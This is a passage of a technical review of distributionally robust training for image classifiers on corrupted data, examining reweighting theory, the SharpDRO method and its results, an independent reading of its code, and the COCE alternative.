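Zhai, Dan and colleagues, who had proposed DORO a year earlier, gave a theoretical explanation in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022). Their analysis covers any algorithm that minimises a weighted average of the losses, whether the weights stay fixed or change at every step. This includes ERM, GroupDRO and DRO over an f-divergence ball.

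The simplest case is a linear model trained with squared loss on n images, with more than n parameters and linearly independent feature vectors. Each gradient step adds a weighted sum of these vectors to the parameters. From a given starting point, the parameters can therefore move only within an n-dimensional space, and exactly one point in that space fits all n labels. If the training error goes to zero, the parameters must converge to that point, however the images were weighted.

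Suppose two images have features (1, 0) and (0, 1), both have a target value of 1, and the parameters start at (0, 0). Giving the second image nine times the weight of the first makes the second parameter reach 1 sooner, but both parameters still end at 1. Zhai and colleagues observed the same behaviour on six MNIST images (five zeros and a one), where ERM, fixed group weights and GroupDRO all converged to the same linear model.

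The proof that the training error goes to zero requires a small learning rate and weights that converge to positive limits. CVaR does not meet the condition on the weights, because it gives most images a weight of zero at each step. The linear result still applies to CVaR if the training error reaches zero.

For neural networks, the theorem requires fully connected layers, a smooth activation function, a particular random initialisation and a very large width. Under these conditions the network behaves almost like a linear model throughout training. With squared loss, the outputs of the reweighted network and the ERM network on any test image eventually differ by at most a constant times d^(−1/4), where d is the width of the layers.

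With the logistic loss, the parameters of a linear classifier grow without limit, but their direction converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, which keeps the closest training image as far as possible from the decision boundary. The weights on the training images do not affect this direction if they converge to positive values. For wide networks, Zhai and colleagues could prove a comparable result only with weight decay, and only for test images not too close to the boundary.

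The theorem on regularisation by Zhai and colleagues agrees with the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues. With squared loss and weight decay, if the training loss falls below ε, the outputs of the reweighted network differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most a multiple of √ε. Regularisation must therefore raise the training loss noticeably before the example weights can matter much. Zhai and colleagues also mention changing the loss. For linear classifiers, the example weights keep their influence if the loss on confident correct answers falls off polynomially, whereas the logistic loss falls off exponentially.

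### What reweighting changes early in training

Weights can still affect how quickly a network learns different classes. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small convolutional network on four MNIST classes, two with 100 training images each and two with 10. With the ordinary loss, the network could tell the two large classes apart by step 40, but could not tell the two small ones apart until step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class size, it had made balanced progress on all four classes by step 70.

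Zhao and Thrampoulidis use a simplified model, in which each image's features are free parameters, to explain why stopping training earlier can help. If the large classes have R times as many images as the small ones, the model takes about √R times as long to learn the difference between two small classes as between two large ones. Weights proportional to one over the square root of class size make the two times equal. Training ends at the same solution with or without weights, which supports the earlier theory about the end of training. However, this work concerns imbalance between classes, and because the features are free parameters, the model leaves out the pixels and any noise in them.

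Zhai and colleagues doubted that early stopping is a general solution. They cited two large comparisons on real datasets in which robust methods did not significantly improve on ERM, even with early stopping. The gains on CelebA and Waterbirds show that early stopping can work when the groups are known and match the shift at test time.

### When the weights matter for corrupted images

None of these experiments used graded image corruption, so how far they apply to corrupted images depends on whether the same conditions hold.

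A typical image classifier has ample capacity. ResNet-18 has 11 million parameters, more than 200 for each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Its last layer has only about 5,000 for ten classes, so loss weights may matter more if one retrains that layer alone. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies loss weighting for last-layer retraining and cites earlier findings that weights affect large models less than small ones. Retraining should use images that the network has not fitted, since its features may already separate the classes perfectly on images it has fitted. The effect of reweighting also depends on how often the program draws noise. A large network can memorise noisy images that the program generates once and saves. Drawing new noise each time an image is loaded makes memorising much harder, and the loss on severely corrupted images may stay well above zero.

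Early stopping can preserve the effect of the weights, but someone has to choose when to stop. Level-5 images barely affect ordinary validation accuracy, and by the theorem of Hu and colleagues, worst-case error over an f-divergence ball is no better as a criterion. The choice therefore requires severity labels in the validation set, even if training does not use them. A validation set of 10,000 images drawn from the Poisson mixture would contain only about 30 at level 5. At a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the measured accuracy on those images would be about 7 points, so the validation set needs extra level-5 images.

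Ordinary weight decay is unlikely to be enough to keep the example weights relevant, judging by the standard-training results on CelebA. A penalty on sharpness, as in SharpDRO, may keep them relevant because the loss at slightly shifted parameters can remain well above zero even when the loss at the current parameters is close to zero. The adversary then still has differences in loss to act on. The theorems of Zhai and colleagues do not cover deep networks trained with such a penalty.

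Severity labels provide informative groups that let a method distinguish classifier A from classifier B. They do not help once the network fits every severity level, as the identical 41.1% for ERM and GroupDRO on CelebA illustrates. Measuring the training loss separately for each level shows whether this has happened. If level 5 still has a clearly higher loss than the clean images late in training, the weights can still shift the balance between them.

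## The SharpDRO experiments on mixtures of severity levels

A large network can reach a low training loss at every severity level and still do badly on new images at the rarest level, because it trained on very few examples of that level. SharpDRO, which Huang and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2023, is meant to close this gap.

Huang and colleagues used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet30 (30 of the ImageNet classes). They corrupted the images with Gaussian noise, JPEG compression, snow or shot noise, using the same single type for training and testing, which gave 12 combinations of dataset and corruption. They trained a Wide ResNet-28-2, which has about 1.5 million parameters, for 200 epochs with a learning rate of 0.03 and a weight decay of 0.0005. They ran every experiment three times and reported the average test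 accuracy at each severity level.

### The photon argument for a Poisson mixture

In photon-limited imaging, a sensor receives so little light that the random arrival of photons shows up as noise. Huang and colleagues similarly treat corruption as an accumulation of small "noise photons", which events such as transmission trigger with some probability during a time interval. Corruption becomes more severe as the sensor captures more of them. Such counts follow a Poisson distribution, so severity level s has probability e^(−λ)λˢ/s!. Huang and colleagues assume λ = 1, which gives the shares listed earlier, from 36.7% for clean images down to 0.3% at level 5.

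The physical justification for this is weak. In a real camera, shot noise is worst when few photons arrive, since a count of 100 photons typically fluctuates by 10% and a count of 10,000 by only 1%. The severity levels are settings that Hendrycks and Dietterich chose for their benchmark, not counts, and snow and JPEG compression have little to do with photons. Severe corruption is plausibly rare in ordinary training data, but the exact shares are an assumption.

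According to Holland and Hamada (2024), in *Making Robust Generalizers Less Rigid with Loss Concentration*, the public code draws a severity level separately for each training image and changes any draw above 5 to 5. The code also holds out about a fifth of the CIFAR training images for validation, which leaves 39,950. Level 5 then has about 146 training images, or about 15 per class on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it has between one and two per class, and on average about 23 of the 100 classes have none. Weighting cannot emphasise level-5 examples in those classes, so the network has to learn from milder corruption and from other classes.

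### The sharpness penalty

Sharpness is the largest rise in loss when the parameters move by at most a distance r:

R(θ) = maximum over ‖ε‖ ≤ r of L(θ + ε) − L(θ).

Here L is an average loss and ε is the change in the parameters. Huang and colleagues set r to 0.05.

Suppose that the loss rises by ½at² at distance t from a minimum. With a = 10, moving by 0.05 raises the loss by 0.0125. With a = 1,000, the same move raises it by 1.25. Both minima may have the same training loss, but the loss on new images has a slightly different shape, so its minimum may lie a little to one side. If the minimum shifts by 0.05, the loss rises 100 times as much at the sharp solution (a = 1,000) as at the flat one (a = 10).

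Huang and colleagues argue that this problem especially affects severely corrupted images. These images are few and far apart in a space with thousands of dimensions, so training hardly explores the area around each one, and the loss on a new noisy image may be high. In their plots, sharpness during training was higher at higher severity levels.

Flatness is an imperfect guide to performance on new images, though. In a simple ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves the predictions unchanged but generally changes the sharpness at a given r.

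Searching for the worst ε among millions of parameters would take too long. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method by Pierre Foret and colleagues, approximates the rise in loss by the product of the gradient and ε. The worst move within distance r then points along the gradient, and the rise is about r times the gradient's length. One training step has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient at the current parameters θ.
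2. Move a distance r in the direction of that gradient, which raises the loss.
3. Compute the gradient at the shifted parameters.
4. Return to θ and take an ordinary descent step with the gradient from part 3.

Because each step needs two gradients, training takes about twice as long as with ERM.

SharpDRO exists in three versions that differ in how the parameters move in part 2. For a gradient of (3, 4) and r = 0.05, they give:

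| Shift ε | Where it appears | Value | Distance moved | Approximate rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r · ∇L/‖∇L‖ | Public code | (0.03, 0.04) | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| r · sign(∇L) | Main text of the paper | (0.05, 0.05) | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| r · ∇L | Convergence proof | (0.15, 0.20) | 0.25 | 1.25 |

The sign version is the worst move when each parameter may change by up to r. Huang and colleagues limit the total distance instead, so the sign version doesn't solve the problem they state. In a network with 1.5 million parameters, it would move the parameters a total distance of about 61 instead of 0.05.

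### The objective with severity labels

When severity labels are available, the adversary gives each level s a share ωₛ, and the shares add up to 1. Let Lₛ be the average loss at level s. SharpDRO then solves

minimise over θ: Σₛ ωₛLₛ(θ) + the sharpness of Σₛ ωₛLₛ at θ,

where the shares ω are those that maximise Σₛ ωₛLₛ(θ). Without the sharpness term, this is GroupDRO. Holland and Hamada point out that the two terms partly cancel. Sharpness is the loss at the worst shifted parameters minus the loss at θ, so adding the loss at θ leaves only the loss at the shifted parameters.

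Suppose level 0 has a loss of 0.05 and level 5 a loss of 0.40, and the shift raises these to 0.08 and 1.10. If level 5 has the whole share, GroupDRO minimizes a loss of 0.40 and SharpDRO minimizes a loss of 1.10. The relative difference grows once the network fits the training data. If both losses are then 0.01 and the shift raises them to 0.03 and 0.60, GroupDRO has almost no loss left to reduce, but SharpDRO still has a loss of 0.60 at level 5.

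However, the adversary chooses the shares from the unshifted losses, without using the sharpness term. When both losses are 0.01, it doesn't favor level 5, although level 5 is much more fragile. Choosing the shares from the shifted losses would avoid this, but Huang and colleagues report no such experiment.

### Results with severity labels

Besides ERM and GroupDRO, Huang and colleagues compared SharpDRO with two methods that use the severity labels in other ways. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for image features on which the same final classifier is optimal at every level. Risk extrapolation (REx) adds a penalty on the variance of the average losses across levels. The table gives test accuracy at level 5 in per cent:

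| Dataset | Corruption | ERM | IRM | REx | GroupDRO | SharpDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 78.8 | 80.0 | 80.5 | 78.2 | 84.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | JPEG | 81.4 | 81.6 | 81.9 | 82.1 | 84.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Snow | 82.6 | 83.2 | 83.0 | 83.5 | 84.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Shot noise | 78.8 | 79.1 | 80.5 | 78.3 | 83.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 50.2 | 50.4 | 51.5 | 50.6 | 53.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | JPEG | 50.6 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 53.1 | 55.3 |
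| CIFAR-100 | Snow | 57.3 | 55.1 | 56.0 | 58.1 | 59.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Shot noise | 47.3 | 48.3 | 48.1 | 49.3 | 51.6 |
| ImageNet30 | Gaussian noise | 65.3 | 64.8 | 66.1 | 66.3 | 68.7 |
| ImageNet30 | JPEG | 78.2 | 79.1 | 78.2 | 79.0 | 82.1 |
| ImageNet30 | Snow | 75.6 | 75.6 | 75.9 | 76.6 | 79.5 |
| ImageNet30 | Shot noise | 64.6 | 62.5 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 67.9 |

SharpDRO has the highest accuracy in all 12 settings and leads the next-best method by 2.4 points on average. It comes first in 68 of the 72 comparisons over all severity levels, and the four exceptions are all on CIFAR-10 with snow or shot noise.

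Averaging the difference from ERM over the 12 settings shows how each method distributes its gains, in percentage points:

| Severity level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | −0.6 | −0.2 | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| SharpDRO | +1.5 | +2.0 | +2.6 | +2.9 | +2.9 | +3.7 |

GroupDRO loses a little accuracy on clean images and gains a little on severely corrupted ones, roughly as one would expect of reweighting. SharpDRO improves accuracy at every severity level. It gains 3.7 points at level 5 and about 1.5 points on clean images, so a good part of the level 5 improvement is higher accuracy in general. The remaining 2.2 points are specific to severe corruption.

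Huang and colleagues say that the gains grow with severity, which is true on average but not in every setting. On CIFAR-100 with snow, the gain over ERM falls from 3.8 points on clean images to 1.9 at level 5. With Gaussian noise on the same dataset, the largest gain is 8.0 points, at level 2, which has more than 60 times as many training images as level 5.

### Selection and sharpness separately

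On CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise, Huang and colleagues also removed one part of the method at a time. Without data selection, SharpDRO becomes SAM on the whole training set. Without the sharpness penalty, it becomes GroupDRO. The table shows test accuracy in per cent, with ERM added for comparison:

| Severity level | ERM | SAM | GroupDRO | SharpDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.9 | 93.2 | 90.2 | 92.9 |
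| 1 | 89.2 | 90.5 | 89.1 | 91.3 |
| 2 | 86.4 | 87.6 | 88.4 | 90.5 |
| 3 | 85.9 | 82.1 | 84.3 | 88.4 |
| 4 | 83.5 | 80.5 | 83.0 | 86.9 |
| 5 | 78.8 | 75.4 | 78.2 | 84.7 |

At level 5, SAM is 3.4 points below ERM and GroupDRO is 0.6 points below it, but SharpDRO, which combines the two, is 5.9 points above ERM. If the effects of SAM and GroupDRO added up, SharpDRO would reach 74.8% instead of 84.7%.

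Huang and colleagues attribute SAM's results to common images dominating the sharpness of the average loss. Levels 0 and 1 make up 73% of the training data, so SAM mostly flattens the loss for clean and slightly noisy images. Its accuracy over the whole mixture rises from 89.0% to 90.3%, but its accuracy on levels 3 to 5 falls. GroupDRO, by contrast, emphasises the rare levels but fits their few images with a sharp loss surface.

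This account fits the numbers, but the numbers come from a single setting, and some useful controls are missing. GroupDRO starts by giving each level a share of 1/6, which for level 5 is already about 55 times its ordinary share. Training with SAM while keeping these shares equal would show whether the adversary contributes anything beyond balancing the levels. This control matters because Sagawa and colleagues found that sampling equally from every group achieved much of GroupDRO's gain on images.

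The GroupDRO baseline may also be weaker than it needs to be. In the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, GroupDRO did best with strong weight decay or early stopping, but Huang and colleagues report no GroupDRO run with more regularisation than their weight decay of 0.0005. Their experiments show that a sharpness penalty helps GroupDRO, but not whether simpler regularisation would help as much.

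On a validation set, SharpDRO had the smallest gradient norm of all methods, and the norm was nearly equal across severity levels. The small norm is unsurprising, because the penalty is approximately r times the gradient norm, so SharpDRO minimises it directly. When Huang and colleagues varied r from 0.01 to 2, larger values improved accuracy on severely corrupted images and reduced it on slightly corrupted ones. They suggest a large r when the difficult data matter most, so in practice r is a second control over the balance between common and rare levels.

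### Label-free selection by a drop in confidence

Severity labels are expensive to obtain in practice, so SharpDRO has a version that scores each image by how much the parameter shift ε* lowers the classifier's confidence:

score = (highest class probability at θ) − (highest class probability at θ + ε*).

Huang and colleagues expect predictions on clean images to be stable under the shift and those on rare, noisy images to be fragile. They took the idea from out-of-distribution detection, which tries to recognise inputs unlike the training data. A detector discards such inputs, whereas SharpDRO gives them more weight. A training step goes as follows:

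1. Compute the predictions and the gradient of the loss on a batch, and store both.
2. Shift the parameters by ε*, which follows from this gradient.
3. Compute the predictions again and subtract to get the scores.
4. Divide each score by the batch's mean score to get the weights.
5. Compute the gradient of the weighted loss at the shifted parameters and add the stored gradient.
6. Return to the original parameters and update them.

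Suppose a batch has three images, and the shift lowers their top probabilities from 0.99 to 0.97, from 0.95 to 0.90 and from 0.80 to 0.50. Their scores are the drops of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.30, which have a mean of 0.123. Dividing each score by the mean gives weights of 0.16, 0.41 and 2.43, so the most fragile image counts 15 times as much as the most stable one. Scoring the images takes almost no extra computation, because SAM already computes predictions at the shifted parameters.

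To support the score, Huang and colleagues plotted its distribution at each severity level after 30 of the 200 epochs, on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise. More severely corrupted images tended to have higher scores, but the distributions overlapped. They attribute the overlap to the network gradually learning the hard images, which lowers their scores. Lower scores alone do not make the weights more equal, since dividing every score by ten leaves the weights unchanged.

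An image can have a high loss but a low score. Suppose the classifier calls a noisy image of a frog a truck with a probability of 0.98, which falls to 0.97 after the shift. The true class has a probability of perhaps 0.01, so the loss is 4.6, but the score is only 0.01. If the classifier labels another image correctly, with a probability that falls from 0.95 to 0.75, the loss is only 0.05 but the score is 0.20. The correctly classified image therefore receives 20 times the weight of the misclassified one.

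The same property may protect against wrong labels. Loss-based selection emphasises a clear photograph of a frog labelled "truck", but selection by the confidence score would give it little weight as long as the classifier stays confident that the photograph shows a frog. Huang and colleagues report no experiment with wrong labels, so this advantage is a conjecture.

The score also has defects. It compares only the highest probabilities, so an image whose prediction switches from "frog" at 0.6 to "truck" at 0.6 scores zero, even though its prediction is unstable. Scores can also be negative, because the shift raises the batch's loss, and when the classifier already favours the wrong class, a higher loss often means more confidence in that class.

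Suppose the third image in the batch above were such a case, with its top probability rising from 0.60 to 0.70. The scores would be 0.02, 0.05 and −0.10, with a mean of −0.01, and the weights would be −2, −5 and 10. The weights would still average 1, but training would now push up the loss on the first two images. Setting negative scores to zero would prevent this, but Huang and colleagues mention no such rule. Readers can't check the code for one because, as Holland and Hamada note, the label-free version is not public.

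### Results without severity labels

For this part, Huang and colleagues chose two baselines that also work without severity labels. Just Train Twice (JTT), which Evan Liu and colleagues proposed in 2021, first trains a classifier briefly and collects the training images that this classifier gets wrong. It then trains a new classifier with extra weight on those images. Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL), by Elliot Creager and colleagues, also begins with an ordinary classifier. It divides the training images into groups that violate IRM's invariance condition as strongly as possible, then trains an invariant classifier using these groups in place of known ones.

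The table gives test accuracy at level 5 in per cent. The last column repeats the results of SharpDRO with severity labels:

| Dataset | Corruption | JTT | EIIL | SharpDRO, label-free | SharpDRO, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 79.8 | 78.8 | 84.3 | 84.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | JPEG | 78.8 | 79.1 | 82.3 | 84.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Snow | 83.2 | 82.3 | 83.8 | 84.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Shot noise | 79.8 | 78.5 | 81.7 | 83.3 |
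| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 51.2 | 52.1 | 54.1 | 53.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | JPEG | 51.9 | 52.2 | 54.8 | 55.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Snow | 57.8 | 57.5 | 60.7 | 59.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Shot noise | 48.6 | 49.5 | 52.7 | 51.6 |
| ImageNet30 | Gaussian noise | 66.5 | 65.0 | 68.4 | 68.7 |
| ImageNet30 | JPEG | 77.4 | 77.2 | 82.5 | 82.1 |
| ImageNet30 | Snow | 73.5 | 75.8 | 78.5 | 79.5 |
| ImageNet30 | Shot noise | 65.0 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 67.9 |

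At level 5, label-free SharpDRO beats both baselines in every setting and beats ERM by 3.4 points on average. On clean images it gains only 0.4 points over ERM on average, so its benefit is more specific to severe corruption than that of the version with labels. Huang and colleagues claim that the method can "perfectly generalize to worst-case data" without annotations, but this is much too strong. With Gaussian noise on CIFAR-100, the method's accuracy falls from 69.6% on clean images to 54.1% at level 5.

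At level 5, JTT and EIIL beat ERM by only 0.2 and 0.1 points on average. JTT may gain so little because few of the images it upweights come from level 5. On CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise, ERM misclassifies 21% of level-5 test images but also 9% of clean ones, and clean images are far more common. If the errors on training images have the same pattern, two thirds of the images that JTT upweights would come from levels 0 and 1, and only 0.6% from level 5. Upweighting all these images would at most double level 5's tiny share of the training weight. JTT works better when a rare group accounts for most of the errors, which isn't the case in this mixture.

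In five of the 12 settings, label-free SharpDRO is more accurate at level 5 than the version with labels. These are CIFAR-100 with Gaussian noise, snow and shot noise, and ImageNet30 with JPEG compression and shot noise. Over all 12 settings, the version with labels leads by only 0.3 points.

One possible reason is that severity labels only roughly indicate how difficult an image is. Labels give every level-5 image the same weight, whether its object fills the frame or is barely visible, while the confidence score can identify fragile images at any level. This could matter more on CIFAR-100, where many classes have one level-5 image or none. The differences may also be partly random, because four of the five are at most 1.1 points.

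This result casts doubt on the idea that SharpDRO works by finding the worst severity level, because exact knowledge of the levels should then help by more than 0.3 points. Most of the gain may instead come from the sharpness penalty, which both versions share, combined with almost any weighting that favours difficult images. An ablation of the label-free version, for instance with random or loss-based weights, would help settle this, but Huang and colleagues report an ablation only for the version with severity labels.

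### The f-divergence ball in theory and in practice

Huang and colleagues describe worst-case data selection as a search for a distribution in an f-divergence ball around the training distribution, but neither version of SharpDRO uses such a ball. They never choose a generator f or a radius ρ.

With severity labels, the adversary has the same freedom as in GroupDRO and can put all the weight on level 5. No divergence constrains it, so only the labels keep it from favouring images for reasons unrelated to severity.

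Without labels, a formula sets the weights, so no maximisation takes place, although the printed objective still contains a maximum over the weights. If no weight is negative, one can calculate the divergence afterwards. The halved chi-squared divergence is 0.52 for the scores 0.02, 0.05 and 0.30, and 0.003 for a batch with scores 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12. The effective radius therefore changes from batch to batch, and the user cannot control it.

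The label-free weights also do not solve the worst-case problem at any radius. In every f-divergence ball, the worst-case weights give an image with a higher loss at least as much weight as one with a lower loss. But the confidently misclassified frog has about 90 times the loss of the other image and a twentieth of the weight. The formal results on worst-case weights therefore do not apply to the label-free method.

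The experiments also omit methods that use an f-divergence ball over single images, such as KL, chi-squared or CVaR. Huang and colleagues cite DORO but do not compare SharpDRO with it. The most informative comparison would combine SAM with CVaR or KL weights on the same mixtures. With the sharpness penalty held constant, it would show whether selecting images by confidence score works better than selecting them by loss.

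### What the convergence theorem covers

Huang and colleagues also prove that the training procedure converges. Let L*(θ) be the largest weighted loss that the adversary can achieve at θ. After T steps with batches of M images,

average of E‖∇L*(θₜ)‖² ≤ 320 · √(3κ⁴ℓΔσ² / (11MT)),

where Δ is the distance of L* from its minimum at the start, σ² limits the variance of the gradient estimates and ℓ limits how fast the gradient changes. The proof assumes a Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition in ω: the squared gradient with respect to ω must be at least 2μ times the distance from the maximum. The number κ is ℓ/μ.

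The bound on the gradient's squared length shrinks as 1/√T, so bringing the length down to ε takes a number of steps proportional to 1/ε⁴. A footnote in the paper gives 1/ε², which would be correct only if ε limited the squared length, but the paper defines ε as a limit on the length. With the corrected rate, SharpDRO needs about as many steps as the simpler of the two algorithms by Zhang and colleagues.

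Because L* contains no sharpness term, the theorem shows only that SharpDRO approaches a stationary point of the ordinary worst-case loss, the same kind of point that GroupDRO is designed to find. The theorem gives no reason to expect a flatter solution or better accuracy on new images.

The proof of this result has to keep the parameter shift small, so it requires r ≤ γ/(2ℓ), where γ is the learning rate, and γ ≤ 1/(128κ²ℓ). If ℓ = 10 and κ = 1, the learning rate can be at most 0.0008 and r at most 0.00004. In the experiments, the learning rate starts at 0.03 and r stays at 0.05, which would satisfy both conditions only if ℓ were at most about 0.26. The code, though not the paper, also lowers the learning rate during training, multiplying it by 0.2 three times according to Holland and Hamada. By the end, the first condition would require ℓ to be below 0.0024.

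The proof and the code use r for different quantities. The proof multiplies r by the gradient, so the shift vanishes as the gradient approaches zero. The code first divides the gradient by its length, so the shift always has length 0.05. The theorem therefore covers a procedure whose sharpness penalty vanishes near a stationary point, while the penalty used in the experiments persists there.

The assumption about ω is also a problem for the version with severity labels. The proof relies on the best shares changing smoothly with θ, but the weighted loss in this version is linear in the shares, so the best choice is to put everything on the level with the highest loss. If levels 4 and 5 have losses of 0.40 and 0.41 and a small step reverses them, the best shares jump from level 5 to level 4. Adding a penalty on the chi-squared divergence, an actual f-divergence term, would make the best shares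 change smoothly and bring the method closer to its theory.

### How precise the accuracies are

Huang and colleagues report accuracies in per cent, with standard deviations mostly between 0.01 and 0.04. If these deviations are in percentage points, 0.02 corresponds to two images out of 10,000 test images. That would be very small, because training the same network from different random starting points usually changes its accuracy by a few tenths of a point.

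The deviations may instead be fractions, in which case 0.02 means two percentage points. The difference between two averages of three runs would then have a standard error of about 1.6 points. SharpDRO's average lead of 2.4 points over the next-best method with labels would be about one and a half standard errors, which is weak evidence in a single setting.

The consistency of the results is stronger evidence than the printed deviations. If all five methods with severity labels were equally good and the 12 settings were independent, SharpDRO would have about a one in 244 million chance of coming first at level 5 in every setting. The settings share three sets of photographs, so they are not fully independent, but random variation is still an unlikely explanation. Unequal tuning is a more serious concern, because Huang and colleagues describe no hyperparameter search for the competing methods,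 and GroupDRO in particular is known to be sensitive to its hyperparameters.

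## An independent reading of the code and tests with smaller networks

All the SharpDRO accuracies given so far come from the researchers who designed the method. Holland and Hamada checked it independently in 2024, in *Making Robust Generalizers Less Rigid with Soft Ascent-Descent*, an earlier version of *Making Robust Generalizers Less Rigid with Loss Concentration*. They worked out from the public code what SharpDRO does at each step, reran the version that uses severity labels, and then changed the network and the mix of severity levels. Like SharpDRO's designers, they had a stake in the comparison, because they were proposing a competing method.

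### What the public code does

Holland and Hamada examined the code as it stood on 27 March 2023, the latest version when they wrote. A training step goes as follows:

1. Compute the average loss at the current parameters θ, with every image counted equally, and store its gradient G.
2. Compute the average loss of each severity level and update the six shares as in GroupDRO, with a step size of 0.01.
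3. Move the parameters a distance r in the direction of G.
4. Compute the gradient H at the shifted parameters, with each level weighted by its share.
5. Return to θ and update it by θ ← θ − γ · (G + H), where γ is the learning rate.

Huang and colleagues state an objective that contains only losses under the worst-case distribution, so nothing in it corresponds to G. Their optimiser is a copy of SAM with two extra lines, one that stores G before the shift and one that adds it back afterwards. They do mention the second step in their supplementary material. Holland and Hamada conclude that the code in effect minimises the ordinary average loss plus a softened sharpness term that reflects all the severity levels.

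The extra gradient limits how much the adversary can change the weights. If we ignore the shift and halve the sum G + H so that the weights average 1, each level's share of the total weight is halfway between its ordinary share and the share the adversary gives it. The ordinary share of level 5 is 0.4% here instead of 0.3%, because the code counts the rare draws above 5 as level 5.

| Severity level | ERM | Code, equal shares at the start | Code, adversary entirely on level 5 |
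|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% | 26.7% | 18.4% |
| 1 | 36.8% | 26.7% | 18.4% |
| 2 | 18.4% | 17.5% | 9.2% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 11.4% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 9.1% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 8.5% | 50.2% |

Huang and colleagues write that "we only focus on worst-case sharpness minimization", but in the code at least half of the weight always follows the ordinary mixture. This may help explain why SharpDRO gained accuracy on clean images while GroupDRO lost a little.

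It also complicates the comparison between the two methods. Setting r to zero in the code does not produce GroupDRO, because G remains. The ablation by Huang and colleagues uses the GroupDRO baseline's scores for the version without a sharpness penalty. If that baseline was ordinary GroupDRO, the ablation removed both the shift and the extra gradient.

The sum also makes the steps longer. When G and H are similar, G + H is about twice as long as G, which has the same effect as training on G with double the learning rate and half the weight decay. Neither paper reports an ERM run with these settings, so some of SharpDRO's lead over ERM could come from the longer steps.

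### A shift in the wrong direction for level 5

The sharpness penalty is supposed to concern the worst level, but the code computes the shift from the average loss. Suppose the gradient of the average loss is (1, 0) and the gradient of the level-5 loss is (3, 4), with r = 0.05. The shift that raises the level-5 loss most is (0.03, 0.04), which raises it by about 0.25. The code instead uses the shift (0.05, 0), which raises it by only 0.15. If the two gradients were at right angles, the shift would hardly change the level-5 loss, and the penalty would reflect almost nothing of how fragile the network is on severe noise.

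The common levels 0 and 1 largely determine the direction. *FairSAM* (2025), which also applies SAM to corrupted images but focuses on demographic groups, describes the same problem in ordinary SAM, where large groups dominate the optimisation and the gains in accuracy are uneven. It gives every group the same total weight and, within each group, gives more weight to images whose loss rises most under a shift. SharpDRO's code reweights the levels when it computes H, after it has already chosen the shift.

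The code does follow the theory in one respect, by treating the six shares as constants when it computes H. This gives the correct gradient of a worst-case loss when the optimal weights are unique.

Holland and Hamada could not check the unpublished label-free version in the same way, and they found it unclear how Huang and colleagues implemented it for their experiments. The original paper is therefore the only evidence for the label-free accuracies.

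### Balanced accuracy and the cost of chasing the worst level

Holland and Hamada compare methods by balanced accuracy, the plain average of the accuracies at the six severity levels, so levels that are rare in training count as much as common ones. For CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise, the accuracies that Huang and colleagues published give a balanced accuracy of 85.8% for ERM, 84.9% for SAM, 85.5% for GroupDRO and 89.1% for SharpDRO. SAM beats ERM on the training mixture but has a lower balanced accuracy.

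The balanced loss is defined in the same way, as the average of the six levels' average losses. It can never exceed the loss at the worst level. Holland and Hamada call the difference between the two the max-balance gap, and they warn that a large gap makes the worst level a poor guide to overall performance. Suppose classifier C has a loss of 0.1 at levels 0 to 4 and 1.0 at level 5, while classifier D has a loss of 0.9 at every level:

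| Classifier | Worst-level loss | Balanced loss | Max-balance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

A method that minimises the loss at the worst level selects D, which is slightly better on the most severe noise and much worse on everything else. This can happen when severe noise destroys so much information that no classifier does well on it. The adversary then keeps its weight on level 5 even though further training helps little there.

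The appropriate measure depends on the use. Holland and Hamada compare the worst-case view to John Rawls's theory of justice, which gives priority to the worst-off, and the balanced view to John Harsanyi's impartial observer. Choosing D might be justified for a camera that must work in the dark. SharpDRO is not designed to maximise balanced accuracy, so it can compare poorly on this measure even when it works as intended.

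### COCE: pulling the losses towards a target

Without severity labels, a method cannot compute the gap between levels. Holland and Hamada's alternative, concentrated OCE (COCE), pushes the losses of all images towards a fixed target τ. (OCE stands for optimised certainty equivalent, a family of risk measures that includes CVaR.) If every image has a loss near τ, so does every severity level, and the gap is small. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the gap is also small when losses vary widely but have the same distribution at every level.

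COCE first transforms each loss to emphasise high values. The transformation can come from CVaR or from exponential tilting, among others. Holland and Hamada's experiments use CVaR over the worst half of the data, α = 0.5, which replaces the loss ℓᵢ by

zᵢ = η + 2 · max(ℓᵢ − η, 0),

where η is the median loss. The average of the zᵢ is the CVaR. Instead of minimising that average, COCE minimises the average of

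√((zᵢ − τ)² + 1) − 1,

which is zero when zᵢ = τ and grows in both directions. The slope of this penalty is negative below τ and positive above it, so the sign of an image's contribution depends on which side of the target it lies.

Take a batch with a median loss of 0.05 and a target of 0.4. Three of its images have losses of 0.02, 0.10 and 1.20:

| Loss | Transformed loss | Distance from the target | Factor on the image's gradient | Effect on the loss |
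|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.35 | 0 | None |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.25 | −0.49 | Ascent |
| 1.20 | 2.35 | 1.95 | 1.78 | Descent |

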